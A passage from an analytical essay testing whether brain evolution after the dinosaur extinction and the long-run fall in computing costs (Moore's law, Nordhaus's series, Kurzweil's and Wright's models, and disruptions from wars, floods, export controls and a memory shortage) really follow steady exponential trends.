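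In the Chinese fossils, average tooth size and the variation in size were highest in the early Paleocene. Tooth shape hardly changed until the late Paleocene, when it became more varied and, in the larger plant-eaters, more complex. The link between tooth shape and performance was also strongest then. The pattern resembles the one in North American brains, with size first and specialization later. But tooth size fell after the early Paleocene, so these fossils do not show bodies growing exponentially for 10 million years. Some subsets of the teeth also gave conflicting trends.

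Species numbers recovered much sooner than brains did. Tseng and colleagues note that the diversity of the mammal group that includes placentals recovered in North America mostly within 0.3 to 1 million years. A million years after the extinction, the continent could have had many mammal species while their relative brain size was still falling.

### Moravec's explanation of fast recovery

Moravec argues that fast recoveries, such as that of birds and mammals in the Paleocene, happen because small relatives of the lost giants regain size and complexity through simple mutations. He also suggests that some inactive DNA sequences preserve ancestral traits.

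The example does not fit the mechanism well. Birds were the small surviving relatives of the large dinosaurs, and they did not regain dinosaur-sized bodies or brains. The new giants were mammals, which had stayed small throughout the age of dinosaurs. Their more distant ancestors included larger animals, but none had a brain like an elephant's, so mammals could not have recovered such a brain from old genes.

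Inactive DNA is unlikely to preserve the instructions for a lost organ over such long periods. Natural selection removes harmful mutations from genes that an animal uses, but not from sequences that have no effect. After tens of millions of years, random mutations would have damaged most of these instructions.

A weaker version of Moravec's idea is more plausible. Small mammals kept working genes for building bodies and brains, and changes in when growth stopped could enlarge both. Such changes would explain why bodies grew quickly, and would help explain why brains enlarged independently in several Eocene groups, since those groups had inherited similar genes. But if simple changes could restore complex adaptations as quickly as body size, relative brain size should not have fallen for 10 million years.

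The simpler explanation is that the extinction removed competitors and left food and living space unused. Animals should then keep getting larger until they fill that space, whereas a lineage re-evolving its ancestors' size should grow fastest until it reaches that size. The evidence from mammals fits the simpler explanation, because they quickly passed any size they had reached under the dinosaurs, and the maximum size on land eventually levelled off.

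### Gaps in the fossil record

A false level shift can appear at the boundary between two periods if researchers measure fossils differently on each side. For example, *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* traces an apparent pattern in whales' relative brain size near the boundary between the Eocene and the Oligocene, about 34 million years ago, to inconsistent methods of estimating body mass. The study instead uses one measurement throughout, the width of the bony joint between the skull and the neck.

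The uneven geography of the fossil record also limits the evidence. About 80 per cent of the known land deposits that span the end-Cretaceous extinction are in North America and only 3 per cent are in Asia, according to Tseng and colleagues. Europe has no known mammals from the earliest Paleocene. The Chinese basins lack directly comparable mammal fossils from just before and after the Paleocene, so researchers cannot use them to measure the original loss. Three-dimensional bird fossils from the age of dinosaurs are also scarce, according to *Fossil basicranium clarifies the origin of the avian central nervous system* (Chiappe, Navalón and colleagues, 2022).

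Missing skulls tend to lower the maximum brain size recorded for a period, because a small sample is less likely to include the largest animals. In a bell-shaped distribution, the largest of 100 specimens is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10 is only about 1.5 above it. If brain sizes varied as much as they do in living toothed whales, the largest brain in the bigger sample would typically be about 2.2 times the size of the largest in the smaller one. If skulls are rare just after an extinction and common later, this effect alone would make both the loss and the recovery look larger by more than one doubling.

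The Permian–Triassic extinction was more severe than the end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed the dinosaurs, but Russell's series has only one data point within 100 million years of the Permian–Triassic event. The end-Cretaceous extinction is the only one for which these studies give even a rough comparison of brain growth before and after. Brain evolution therefore provides only one example to support Moravec's claim that growth "often" resumes faster.

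## How fast computing grew and what produced the growth

Computing offers far more data than the fossil record. Russell had fifteen data points for 700 million years of brain evolution, whereas the economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 calculators and computers. But claim (c), that computing grew exponentially, depends on how computing is measured. People use "Moore's law" for transistor counts, processor speed, memory and price-performance, which have grown at different rates.

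### Several quantities under one name

Moore's 1965 article was about how many components to put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spread the chip's fixed costs more thinly but also made more chips defective, so the cost per component was lowest at some intermediate number. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Moore put this number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

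In 1975 Moore turned from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. He attributed their 64,000-fold growth since 1959 to three factors multiplied together: chips had become 20 times larger, components had become 32 times denser, and "circuit and device cleverness" had contributed a factor of 100. But Tuomi points out that Moore's latest example was a chip that held only 16,384 bits. Moore's own graph placed it at about 32,000 components, which requires a cleverness factor of only 50. Moore expected the gains from cleverness to run out, so he lengthened his forecast doubling time to two years.

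In the 1980s, other writers restated Moore's law as a doubling of transistor counts every 18 months. In the 1990s they applied the same figure to processing power, then to processing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi argues that none of these versions fits the data. The economist Arnold Kling, summarizing Tuomi, suggests a doubling time closer to three years. But transistor counts on leading chips did double about every two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, or 14.2 doublings in 29 years.

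Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Until then, a chip's power consumption had depended on its area rather than on its number of transistors (Dennard scaling). After this relation broke down, raising clock speeds further would have overheated the chips, so manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help a computer finish many tasks at once but do little to speed up a single task. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that single-task performance improved more slowly after about 2005, whereas the number of tasks completed in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015.

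Growth in memory and storage also slowed. According to a textbook cited in Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), the capacity of a chip of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard-disk capacity per dollar grew exponentially for about 30 years but improved little between 2011 and 2014.

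Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey later put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on leading logic chips | 1971–2000 | 2.05 years |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | Two decades to 1998 | 1.5 years |
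| | 2006–2010 | 4 years |
| Computations per joule | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years |
| | After 2000 | About 2.6 years |
| Computation per dollar, ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Computation per dollar, graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |

The last five rows convert rates from Coyle and Hampton, who report the annual change in the base-10 logarithm of cost as a percentage. Their 1.4 per cent for ordinary processors after 2015 means cost fell by a factor of $10^{0.014}$ a year, or about 3 per cent, and halved in $0.301/0.014$, or about 21 years. The 1.4 per cent is an average of very different results. The cost of completing many whole-number calculations halved every 6 years, while the cost of a given speed on single tasks with decimal numbers rose.

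Their abstract dates the slowdown in the falling cost of computation to the mid-2010s, but their estimates for ordinary processors show that the rate of decline had already more than halved after 2005. Graphics processors improved faster because they perform many simple calculations in parallel, which also suits them to machine learning.

### Two centuries of computing cost

No single test suits both a mechanical adding machine and a personal computer. Nordhaus therefore linked several tests into a chain. He used the time taken for an addition until about 1944, then formulas based on a machine's memory and arithmetic speed, and finally standard sets of programs. One of the formulas is Moravec's:

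$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2 M + L/2}{(7\,t_{\text{add}} + t_{\text{mult}})/8}.$$

Here $M$ is the size of the memory, $L$ is the length in bits of the numbers the machine handles, and the two $t$ terms are the times for an addition and a multiplication. The top line estimates the information in one instruction, and the bottom line is the average time per instruction if a program contains seven additions for each multiplication.

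Nordhaus's scale assigns a score of 1 to a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. To check whether errors had built up across the linked tests behind the index, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula, compared with 410 billion times by the index.

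Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its working life and added running costs where he could estimate them. The inflation-adjusted cost of computing power fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, which is nearly 43 halvings. That averages one halving every 3.7 years, but almost all the change came after the 1940s:

| Period | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No statistically significant fall |
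| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The best estimate for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The halving time varied by a factor of more than three even within the electronic era, and Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.

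Performance also grew at a different rate from transistor counts. From 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than a doubling every 18 months would imply. Coyle and Hampton, whose data start in 1998, found that processors improved more slowly than even a doubling every two years. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because the first is based mostly on prices of whole computers and the second on prices of processors.

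Moravec's doubling time, which fell from two years to one by the late 1990s, was 18 months in the 1980s. Kurzweil's, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, falls from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one at the end. He fitted a formula to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

$$S = 10^{\,6\,(20.4/6)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11}.$$

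The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. By 2018 it should have been just under one year, but the measured doubling time for graphics processors between 2015 and 2022 was 3.7 years.

The series differ most in the decades before the Second World War. Doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper, but in Nordhaus's data the typical cost fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. His early evidence is thin. He considered price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies he found, and published estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) also warns that an earlier version of his data seemed to differ from other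 sources by orders of magnitude, and does not explain why.

### How the choice of machines shapes the line

Agreement between the long series is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share data. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, much of Nordhaus's data comes from Moravec's list, as does much of the data that the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. In his 2007 paper, Nordhaus credits army manuals and two other compilations for the data on most machines built after 1945, so his later points may be more independent than his earlier ones.

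Moravec noticed that the machines on his chart differed less in value for money in the 1990s than before, and suggested that competition was driving out the poor ones. A 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, objects that this selection could make growth seem to speed up even if it did not. Suppose that the machines on sale are spread evenly over a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, and that all but the best disappear within a decade. The average then rises about threefold on top of the real growth. If the best machines double in power every 1.5 years, the average will seem to double every 1.2 years. On these assumptions, selection would explain about half of the speed-up that Moravec reported between the 1980s and the late 1990s.

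The measured speed of the oldest devices depends on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, but a user with the lowest Japanese abacus licence was only 10 per cent faster. Estimates for modern machines also depend on the choice of test. Two sets of office programs, run on the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999, gave doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years for performance per dollar.

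When computers contain different kinds of processor, the result also depends on the weight given to each. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much people used graphics processors, so they tried several assumptions. The cost of computing halved every 16 years after 2015 if these chips did 5 per cent of the work by the end of the period, and every 3.6 years if they did half of it.

Such differences are hard to see on graphs that cover long periods, just as errors are hard to see on the plot of brain mass. Grace (2017) says that points accurate only to within a factor of a thousand are useless for finding out what happened in the last few years. AI Impacts estimates that growth over the preceding quarter of a century was tenfold every four years, a doubling time of 1.2 years. A decade at 3.4 years per doubling would leave computers about 40 times less cost-effective than if the old trend had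 continued. That gap would take up an eighth of the height of Nordhaus's graph, which may help explain why Muehlhauser and Rieber still saw an exponential trend in computation per dollar in 2014.

The same problem arose in a dispute between Kurzweil and Tuomi. Kurzweil answered Tuomi's criticism by comparing a computer he used in 1967, which ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, with a recent 1,000-MIPS machine that cost $2,000. If "several million" means five million, price-performance improved ten-million-fold in about 35 years, doubling every 1.5 years on average. But two machines are too few to show whether the rate was constant.

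### Growth faster than exponential

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested directly whether the growth rate was constant. They used Koh and Magee's data on information storage, transmission and calculation, each measured with and without adjusting for cost, which gave six series. They kept only record performances, so they did not need a representative sample of all machines. Five of the series reach back to the nineteenth century.

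Their model allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential:

$$y(t) = \bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the starting level and speed. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential $e^{\alpha+\beta t}$. In general, the doubling time at date $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\,\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr),$$

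which changes by $\lambda \ln 2$ years per year. A negative $\lambda$ therefore makes the doubling time shrink steadily until it reaches zero, when performance becomes infinite.

In all six series, $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant. The fitted curves reach infinite performance at a finite date, but the researchers do not expect this to happen, and the dates are too uncertain to mean much. Two exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account, fitted slightly better than these curves in five of the six series. The single exponential clearly failed, but the differences between the other two models were too small to choose between them.

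Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, just as growth was slowing. The data are good evidence that doubling times were shrinking before then, but later processor data contradict the forecast that they would keep shrinking.

### Kurzweil's feedback

Kurzweil explains exponential growth by feedback. Better computers help people learn how to build still better ones. If $V$ is computing power per unit of cost and $W$ is knowledge of how to build computers, he assumes

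$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1c_2W$, so

$$W = W_0\,e^{c_1c_2t},$$

where $W_0$ is the starting amount of knowledge. Both knowledge and computing power double every $\ln 2/(c_1c_2)$ years.

To explain acceleration, he adds resources $N = c_3e^{c_4t}$, which also grow exponentially, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to $N$ times $V$. The result is a double exponential:

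$$W \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\,e^{c_4t}\right).$$

Engineers do design chips on computers, so the feedback is real, but the equations assume most of what they are meant to explain. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to $W^a$, growth is exponential only when $a$ is exactly 1. The doubling time lengthens if $a$ is below 1, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if $a$ is above 1, which Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy appear to be finite. He calls his assumption that $V$ rises in direct proportion to $W$ conservative, because inventions often multiply one another's effects. But he has no independent measure of $W$, so he cannot show that $a$ equals 1. His version with growing resources also predicts acceleration, but price-performance improved more slowly after 2005 even though the industry kept investing more.

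### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different explanation, based on the falling cost of aircraft. In his law, cost depends on experience, which he measured by the total number of units produced so far. If $x$ is cumulative production, the cost of one more unit is

$$c = Bx^{-w},$$

where $B$ and $w$ are constants. With $w = 0.5$, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 29 per cent.

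Time does not appear in this equation, but if production grows exponentially, so that $x = x_0e^{gt}$, then

$$c = Bx_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt}.$$

Cost then falls exponentially, halving every $\ln 2/(wg)$ years. If cumulative production doubles every year and $w$ is 0.5, cost halves every two years. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* credits the political scientist Devendra Sahal with pointing out this equivalence in 1979.

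Nagy, Farmer, Jessika Trancik and others compared Wright's law with Moore's law across many industries. Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's steady exponential fall, because production of many products grows exponentially. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* quotes an outside engineer, Erin Baker, who was surprised that both laws fit past data equally well.

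Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions only when production stops growing at a steady rate. If production growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while a fixed exponential trend like Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Even if Wright's law fits the data well, this does not prove that experience lowers costs, because people also buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper for some other reason.

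### The research needed to keep up the pace

Transistor counts rose at a steady rate only because companies kept increasing their research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers. By this measure, doubling the density of chips in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

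A simple model shows what this implies. Let $A$ be transistor density and $R$ be research effort, and suppose that progress becomes harder as density rises:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R\,A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate, $k$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly progress becomes harder. The growth rate stays constant only if $R$ grows $\beta$ times as fast as $A$. Between 1971 and 2014, $R$ increased 18-fold, which is about 6.7 per cent a year, while $A$ doubled every two years, which is about 35 per cent a year, both as continuous rates. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a $\beta$ of about 0.19, so each doubling of density needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

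The model implies that if research effort had stopped growing, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four within about 15 years. The constant doubling time for transistors therefore depended partly on growing research budgets, and we can infer little from it about what a fixed amount of research would achieve. Kurzweil's basic equations have no term for the growing difficulty of making further improvements.

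### Hardware in 2026

Transistor counts are still close to Moore's forecast. Nvidia says Rubin, its 2026 AI processor, has 336 billion transistors, about 8,000 times as many as the Pentium 4 had. That is 13 doublings in just under 26 years. But Rubin combines two pieces of silicon, each about four times as large as a Pentium 4. The number of transistors per unit of area doubled only about every 2.6 years.

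Transistors may no longer be getting cheaper. At a 2023 engineering conference, Milind Shah of Google presented estimates that the cost per transistor had stopped falling with the 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which entered production around 2011. Such estimates are uncertain because chipmakers keep their contract prices private. If they are right, the trend in Moore's 1965 article, which was about the cheapest chips, ended around 2011, while transistor counts kept growing for more than a decade afterwards.

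AI chips have nevertheless kept improving. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos of the research organization Epoch AI, found that the chips' price-performance doubled every 2.1 years and their energy efficiency every 3 years. Epoch AI later estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips rises by about 40 per cent a year, which doubles it in about two years. Coyle and Hampton's slower rate for price-performance comes from a broader sample of graphics processors. AI chips also gained about tenfold in performance by calculating with less precise numbers. Each change to a shorter number format is a level shift, and designers cannot shorten numbers indefinitely.

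The total amount of computing can grow much faster than any of these measures, because buyers can spend more. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning and Lewis, 2017) distinguishes exponential growth in chips, in whole systems and in the number of users. Systems can improve faster than chips. For example, the speed of the fastest supercomputer increased 4,700-fold between June 1993 and November 2006, doubling every 1.1 years. But a supercomputer that IBM sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

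If spending doubles every $T_S$ years and price-performance every $T_P$ years, the doubling time $T_C$ of the computing that people buy satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_S} + \frac{1}{T_P}.$$

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had doubled every seven months since 2022. With price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, spending would have to double about every ten months to produce that growth, and would account for nearly three-quarters of it. If spending stayed level, the computing power bought each year would double only every 2.1 years.

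## What wars, recessions and changes of technology did to computing

Chip progress has required ever more researchers, and the total supply of computing grows mostly because buyers spend more, so a depression or a war should affect computing's growth. The boldest version of claim (c) is that such events have no effect. In a 2009 talk at Stanford, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson said that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy" and that the Great Depression, the recessions and both world wars had no meaningful effect on the trajectory.

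Jurvetson repeats the claim in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), which presents his extended version of Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar. The chart covers an improvement by a factor of $10^{21}$, which is about 70 doublings, or one every 1.8 years on average. Jurvetson believes that progress in computing produces economic growth, rather than the reverse.

Kurzweil makes a narrower claim about recessions. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* describes them as a weak cycle in economic growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to its old path. In his equations, the growth of computing is proportional to the resources people devote to it. Suppose a recession holds those resources 30 per cent below their path for three years, while price-performance would otherwise double every year. Computing then loses 0.9 of a year's growth. Even if spending recovers fully,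 computers remain about 54 per cent as powerful per dollar as they would have been.

That level shift is permanent, but it is only 0.9 doublings on a chart 70 doublings high, or just over 1 per cent of the height. A smooth line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence that computing grows independently of spending, because Kurzweil's model, in which computing depends on spending, would produce nearly the same line.

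### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Kurzweil (2007) argues that every technology follows an S-curve, and that as it nears its limit, pressure builds to research a replacement. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, then switched to transistors. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

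Suppose that all the S-curves have the same shape, but each technology's ceiling is $g$ times as high as the last one's and each arrives $T$ years later. The best performance available, $P$, then satisfies

$$P(t+T) = g\,P(t).$$

If a new technology arrives every $T$ years and each has a performance ceiling $g$ times as high as the last, performance doubles every $T/\log_2 g$ years on average, though it rises unevenly within each interval. For example, if technologies arrive 20 years apart and each ceiling is 100 times as high as the last, the doubling time is about 3 years.

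This result holds only if successors arrive on time and bring comparable gains. If one successor arrives ten years late and later ones keep their 20-year spacing, performance stays at a tenth of the old trend, which is a level shift. If each later technology's ceiling is only ten times its predecessor's, the doubling time rises to 6 years, which is a slope shift. Growth also slows if the intervals between technologies keep getting longer.

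The change from tubes to transistors met both conditions. On Edge, Kurzweil notes that radios and other small products already used transistors when tubes reached their limit. In Nordhaus's data, tube computers appear from 1942 to 1961 and transistor computers from 1956 to 1979, an overlap of five years. The change barely slowed the fall in the cost of computing, which was almost as fast in the decade after 1955 as in the decade before.

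The transistor, however, was invented at Bell Labs in 1947 because the telephone network needed better components. Tube computers had only just appeared, so pressure from computing does not explain why the transistor was ready when computer makers needed it. Another industry may not supply the next solution.

The earlier changes brought much smaller gains. Electromechanical calculators joined mechanical ones in Nordhaus's data in 1902, but the cost of computing hardly fell before the 1940s. The relay machines in his data span only 1939 to 1944, which is barely long enough for an S-curve. A succession of technologies produces exponential growth only if each is a large improvement on the last.

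### The Depression and the Second World War

The Depression is a poor test of Jurvetson's claim because computing improved so slowly before 1945. Nordhaus estimates that costs fell by 0.6 per cent a year in that period, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. A decade without any progress would have left costs only about 6 per cent higher than if the trend had continued, well within the uncertainty of the early data. He also fitted one growth rate to the whole period, so his regression has no separate estimate for the 1930s.

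According to Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing doubled every three years early in the twentieth century. A decade without progress would then have left it at a tenth of the level the trend predicted, which should be visible on a chart. But the disagreement is then about the pre-war data, little of which Nordhaus considered reliable.

The clearest figures for the First World War are Nordhaus's counts of calculator production. Manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910 and 780,000 in the following decade. The war did not stop the spread of calculators, but production figures don't measure how much calculation a dollar bought.

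The Second World War coincides with the statistically clearest change of trend in Nordhaus's data. At the rate estimated for the years before 1945, the cost of computing would have taken more than a century to halve. Afterwards it halved every year and a half. The first electronic machines were extremely fast but extremely expensive, so speed improved before price-performance did. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as the median machine of 1900 to 1939, but the median cost of a unit of computing power fell only to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level.

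The war probably contributed to this change. Governments needed to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and they paid for machines that few businesses would have bought. The US Army, for example, funded ENIAC, an early electronic computer finished after the war. But relays and vacuum tubes were already common in telephones and radios, and engineers had begun to build relay computers before the war. The war may have brought electronic computing forward by some years rather than created it, and one event is not enough to tell which.

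Either answer contradicts the claim that the war did not change the long-run trend. The case fits Moravec's claim that growth speeds up after disruptions, but not his explanation. He expects growth to collapse and then recover by drawing on surviving designs, but computing did not collapse during the war.

### The slow decade after 1975

The next possible disruption is the decade from 1975 to 1985. The cost of computing fell at a continuous rate of about 22 per cent a year, compared with 36 per cent in the decade before. By 1985, computing cost more than four times as much as it would have at the earlier rate. The cost then fell at a continuous rate of 74 per cent a year, enough to return it to the earlier trend by about 1989.

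This decade began just after one recession and included two more, but that does not establish a link between the recessions and the slowdown. The slowdown just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, whereas the later acceleration is very clear. Nordhaus also got somewhat different dates for the slowdown when he compared typical machines in successive decades.

A slow change of technology could have produced the same pattern. The first microprocessors appeared in 1971, but they were weak, and transistor computers remain in Nordhaus's data until 1979. Growth accelerated only after microprocessors had become powerful enough to replace larger machines. If the slow change explains the pattern, microprocessors were available on time but took more than a decade to match the machines they replaced.

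### The end of rising clock speeds

Processor clock speed doubled roughly every 2.5 years between the 1990s and the early 2000s, but growth then slowed sharply. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion steps a second, in 2004. A 2024 model can briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, an increase of only about 0.7 doublings in 20 years.

Defenders of the long-run trend can fairly say that another measure took over, because extra processor cores kept raising the number of tasks completed in a given time. But this applies to performance, and Jurvetson's chart shows performance per dollar. Converting Coyle and Hampton's estimates to halving times shows that the cost of a given performance fell more slowly on all four of their tests:

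| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many whole-number tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Many decimal-number tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| One whole-number task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| One decimal-number task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |

The slowdown is statistically significant on every test except single whole-number tasks. Even for graphics processors, costs fell more slowly after 2005 than they had for ordinary processors before then. This lasting change in slope came from the heat limit on clock speed and began three years before the 2008 financial crisis.

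Competition also affects prices. Coyle and Hampton found that the inflation-adjusted price of renting computers from Amazon in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and more slowly afterwards. The competitor's entry changed how much computing a dollar bought without any change in the design of chips.

### Waves in chip density

Moore's law, the classic example of steady growth, looks uneven up close. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examines the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold in each year from 1959 to 2013. It uses transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, because manufacturers can also add transistors by making chips larger. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years.

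They found six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 33 months, the same as they got by fitting an exponential to the data since 1973. The waves therefore add up to something close to an exponential, as the S-curve model predicts.

Most of the waves came with a new manufacturing method or transistor design. Such a successor may have to exist years before manufacturers adopt it. Deep-ultraviolet lithography, for example, prints finer patterns on silicon. Researchers demonstrated it with lasers in 1982, manufacturers adopted it in the 1990s, and every Intel processor released since 1998 has depended on it.

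The waves do not follow the business cycle. Three have their midpoints in 1980, 1991 and 2008, each during or close to a US recession. This supports Jurvetson, at least for chip density. Companies plan new manufacturing processes years in advance, so a short recession may come too late to stop the work.

The statistical evidence for six separate waves is weaker than the evidence against a single smooth curve. Burg and Ausubel scored models on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for extra constants. Lower scores are better. Two joined exponentials scored −26, two S-curves −40 and six S-curves −46. But the routine that found starting values for the six waves searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it was likely to find plateaus. Data from one manufacturer also tend to rise in steps, because each company introduces a new process only every few years.

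In their data, miniaturization has slowed since 2000. They project one or possibly two more waves before density levels off, which they call a speculative leap. EEJournal reports that a more recent Intel process, Intel 4, has twice the density of its predecessor, Intel 7. That could be the start of another wave, but a tenfold increase would need more than three such doublings.

### Floods, shortages and export controls

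In 2011, floods closed factories in Thailand, which made roughly 40 per cent of the world's hard disks. Prices of some disks at least doubled within weeks, and took about two years to return to their earlier level. Because storage had been getting cheaper before the floods, a return to the earlier price still left it above the trend. If the price had been halving every two years, two years without progress would leave it at twice the trend.

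Muehlhauser and Rieber found that disk capacity per dollar improved little between 2011 and 2014, and that it then grew more slowly than before the 2011 floods in Thailand. The floods raised prices temporarily, but they probably did not cause the lasting slowdown alone. It may also have come from reduced competition, after the two largest manufacturers bought competitors in 2011 and 2012, and from a recording method that was approaching its limits.

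The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 affected prices and deliveries more than chip design. Graphics cards sold for far more than their list prices in 2021, but prices came back down in 2022, when demand from cryptocurrency miners collapsed. Coyle and Hampton suggest that shortages may have further slowed the fall in the cost of computing, but point out that the slowdown began earlier. They fitted one growth rate to the whole period from 2015 to 2022, so they could not have detected a separate jump during the shortage. They also tried to use each processor's price at release, which would leave out most later mark-ups.

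Export controls divided the market for AI chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia later designed the slower H20 for Chinese buyers. By Epoch AI's figures, the H20 delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in early 2024, and less than a fifth as much as the newer GB200 by early 2025. At Epoch AI's average doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, H20 buyers were about two and a half years behind in early 2024 and about four years behind by early 2025.

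These figures measure peak arithmetic speed, which the American rules limited. The H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, so its disadvantage is smaller when it runs finished AI models than when it trains new ones.

The controls also slightly slowed improvement worldwide. Across all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose about 5 per cent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024. Without the H20, it would have risen about 12 per cent a year. Both rates are far below the average of 49 per cent for 2023 to 2025, so most of the slowdown came from waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Once buyers switched to Blackwell, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

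The memory shortage that began in 2025 affects a different part of the computer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM. As they moved production towards the stacked memory that AI processors use, ordinary memory became scarce, and its price continued to rise in 2026. Retail prices for some memory kits at least tripled. If memory per dollar had been doubling every four years, a tripling of its price would undo more than six years of progress. New memory factories take years to build, so it is too early to know whether prices will return to their earlier trend.

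Measures of processing power can miss such a memory shortage almost completely. In Moravec's formula, halving the memory of a modern personal computer lowers its power by only 1 or 2 per cent, because the formula uses the logarithm of memory size. Epoch AI's series would also miss most of the shortage, because the series ends in 2025, leaves out the cost of the rest of the server and assigns most chips one fixed price. Yet the economy affected computing in this case, as AI companies' spending raised the price of memory for everyone else.

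### Whether the trend could fail

Defenders of the long-run trend answer most of these cases by pointing to a new technology that replaced the stalled one. Transistors took over when tubes stopped improving, and designers added cores and turned to graphics processors when clock speeds stopped rising. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* describes the lead passing from Intel to Nvidia and then to chips built only for neural networks, and calls further changes inevitable. Its chart shows only the best machines and omits thousands of others, including everything Intel made in the past 15 years.

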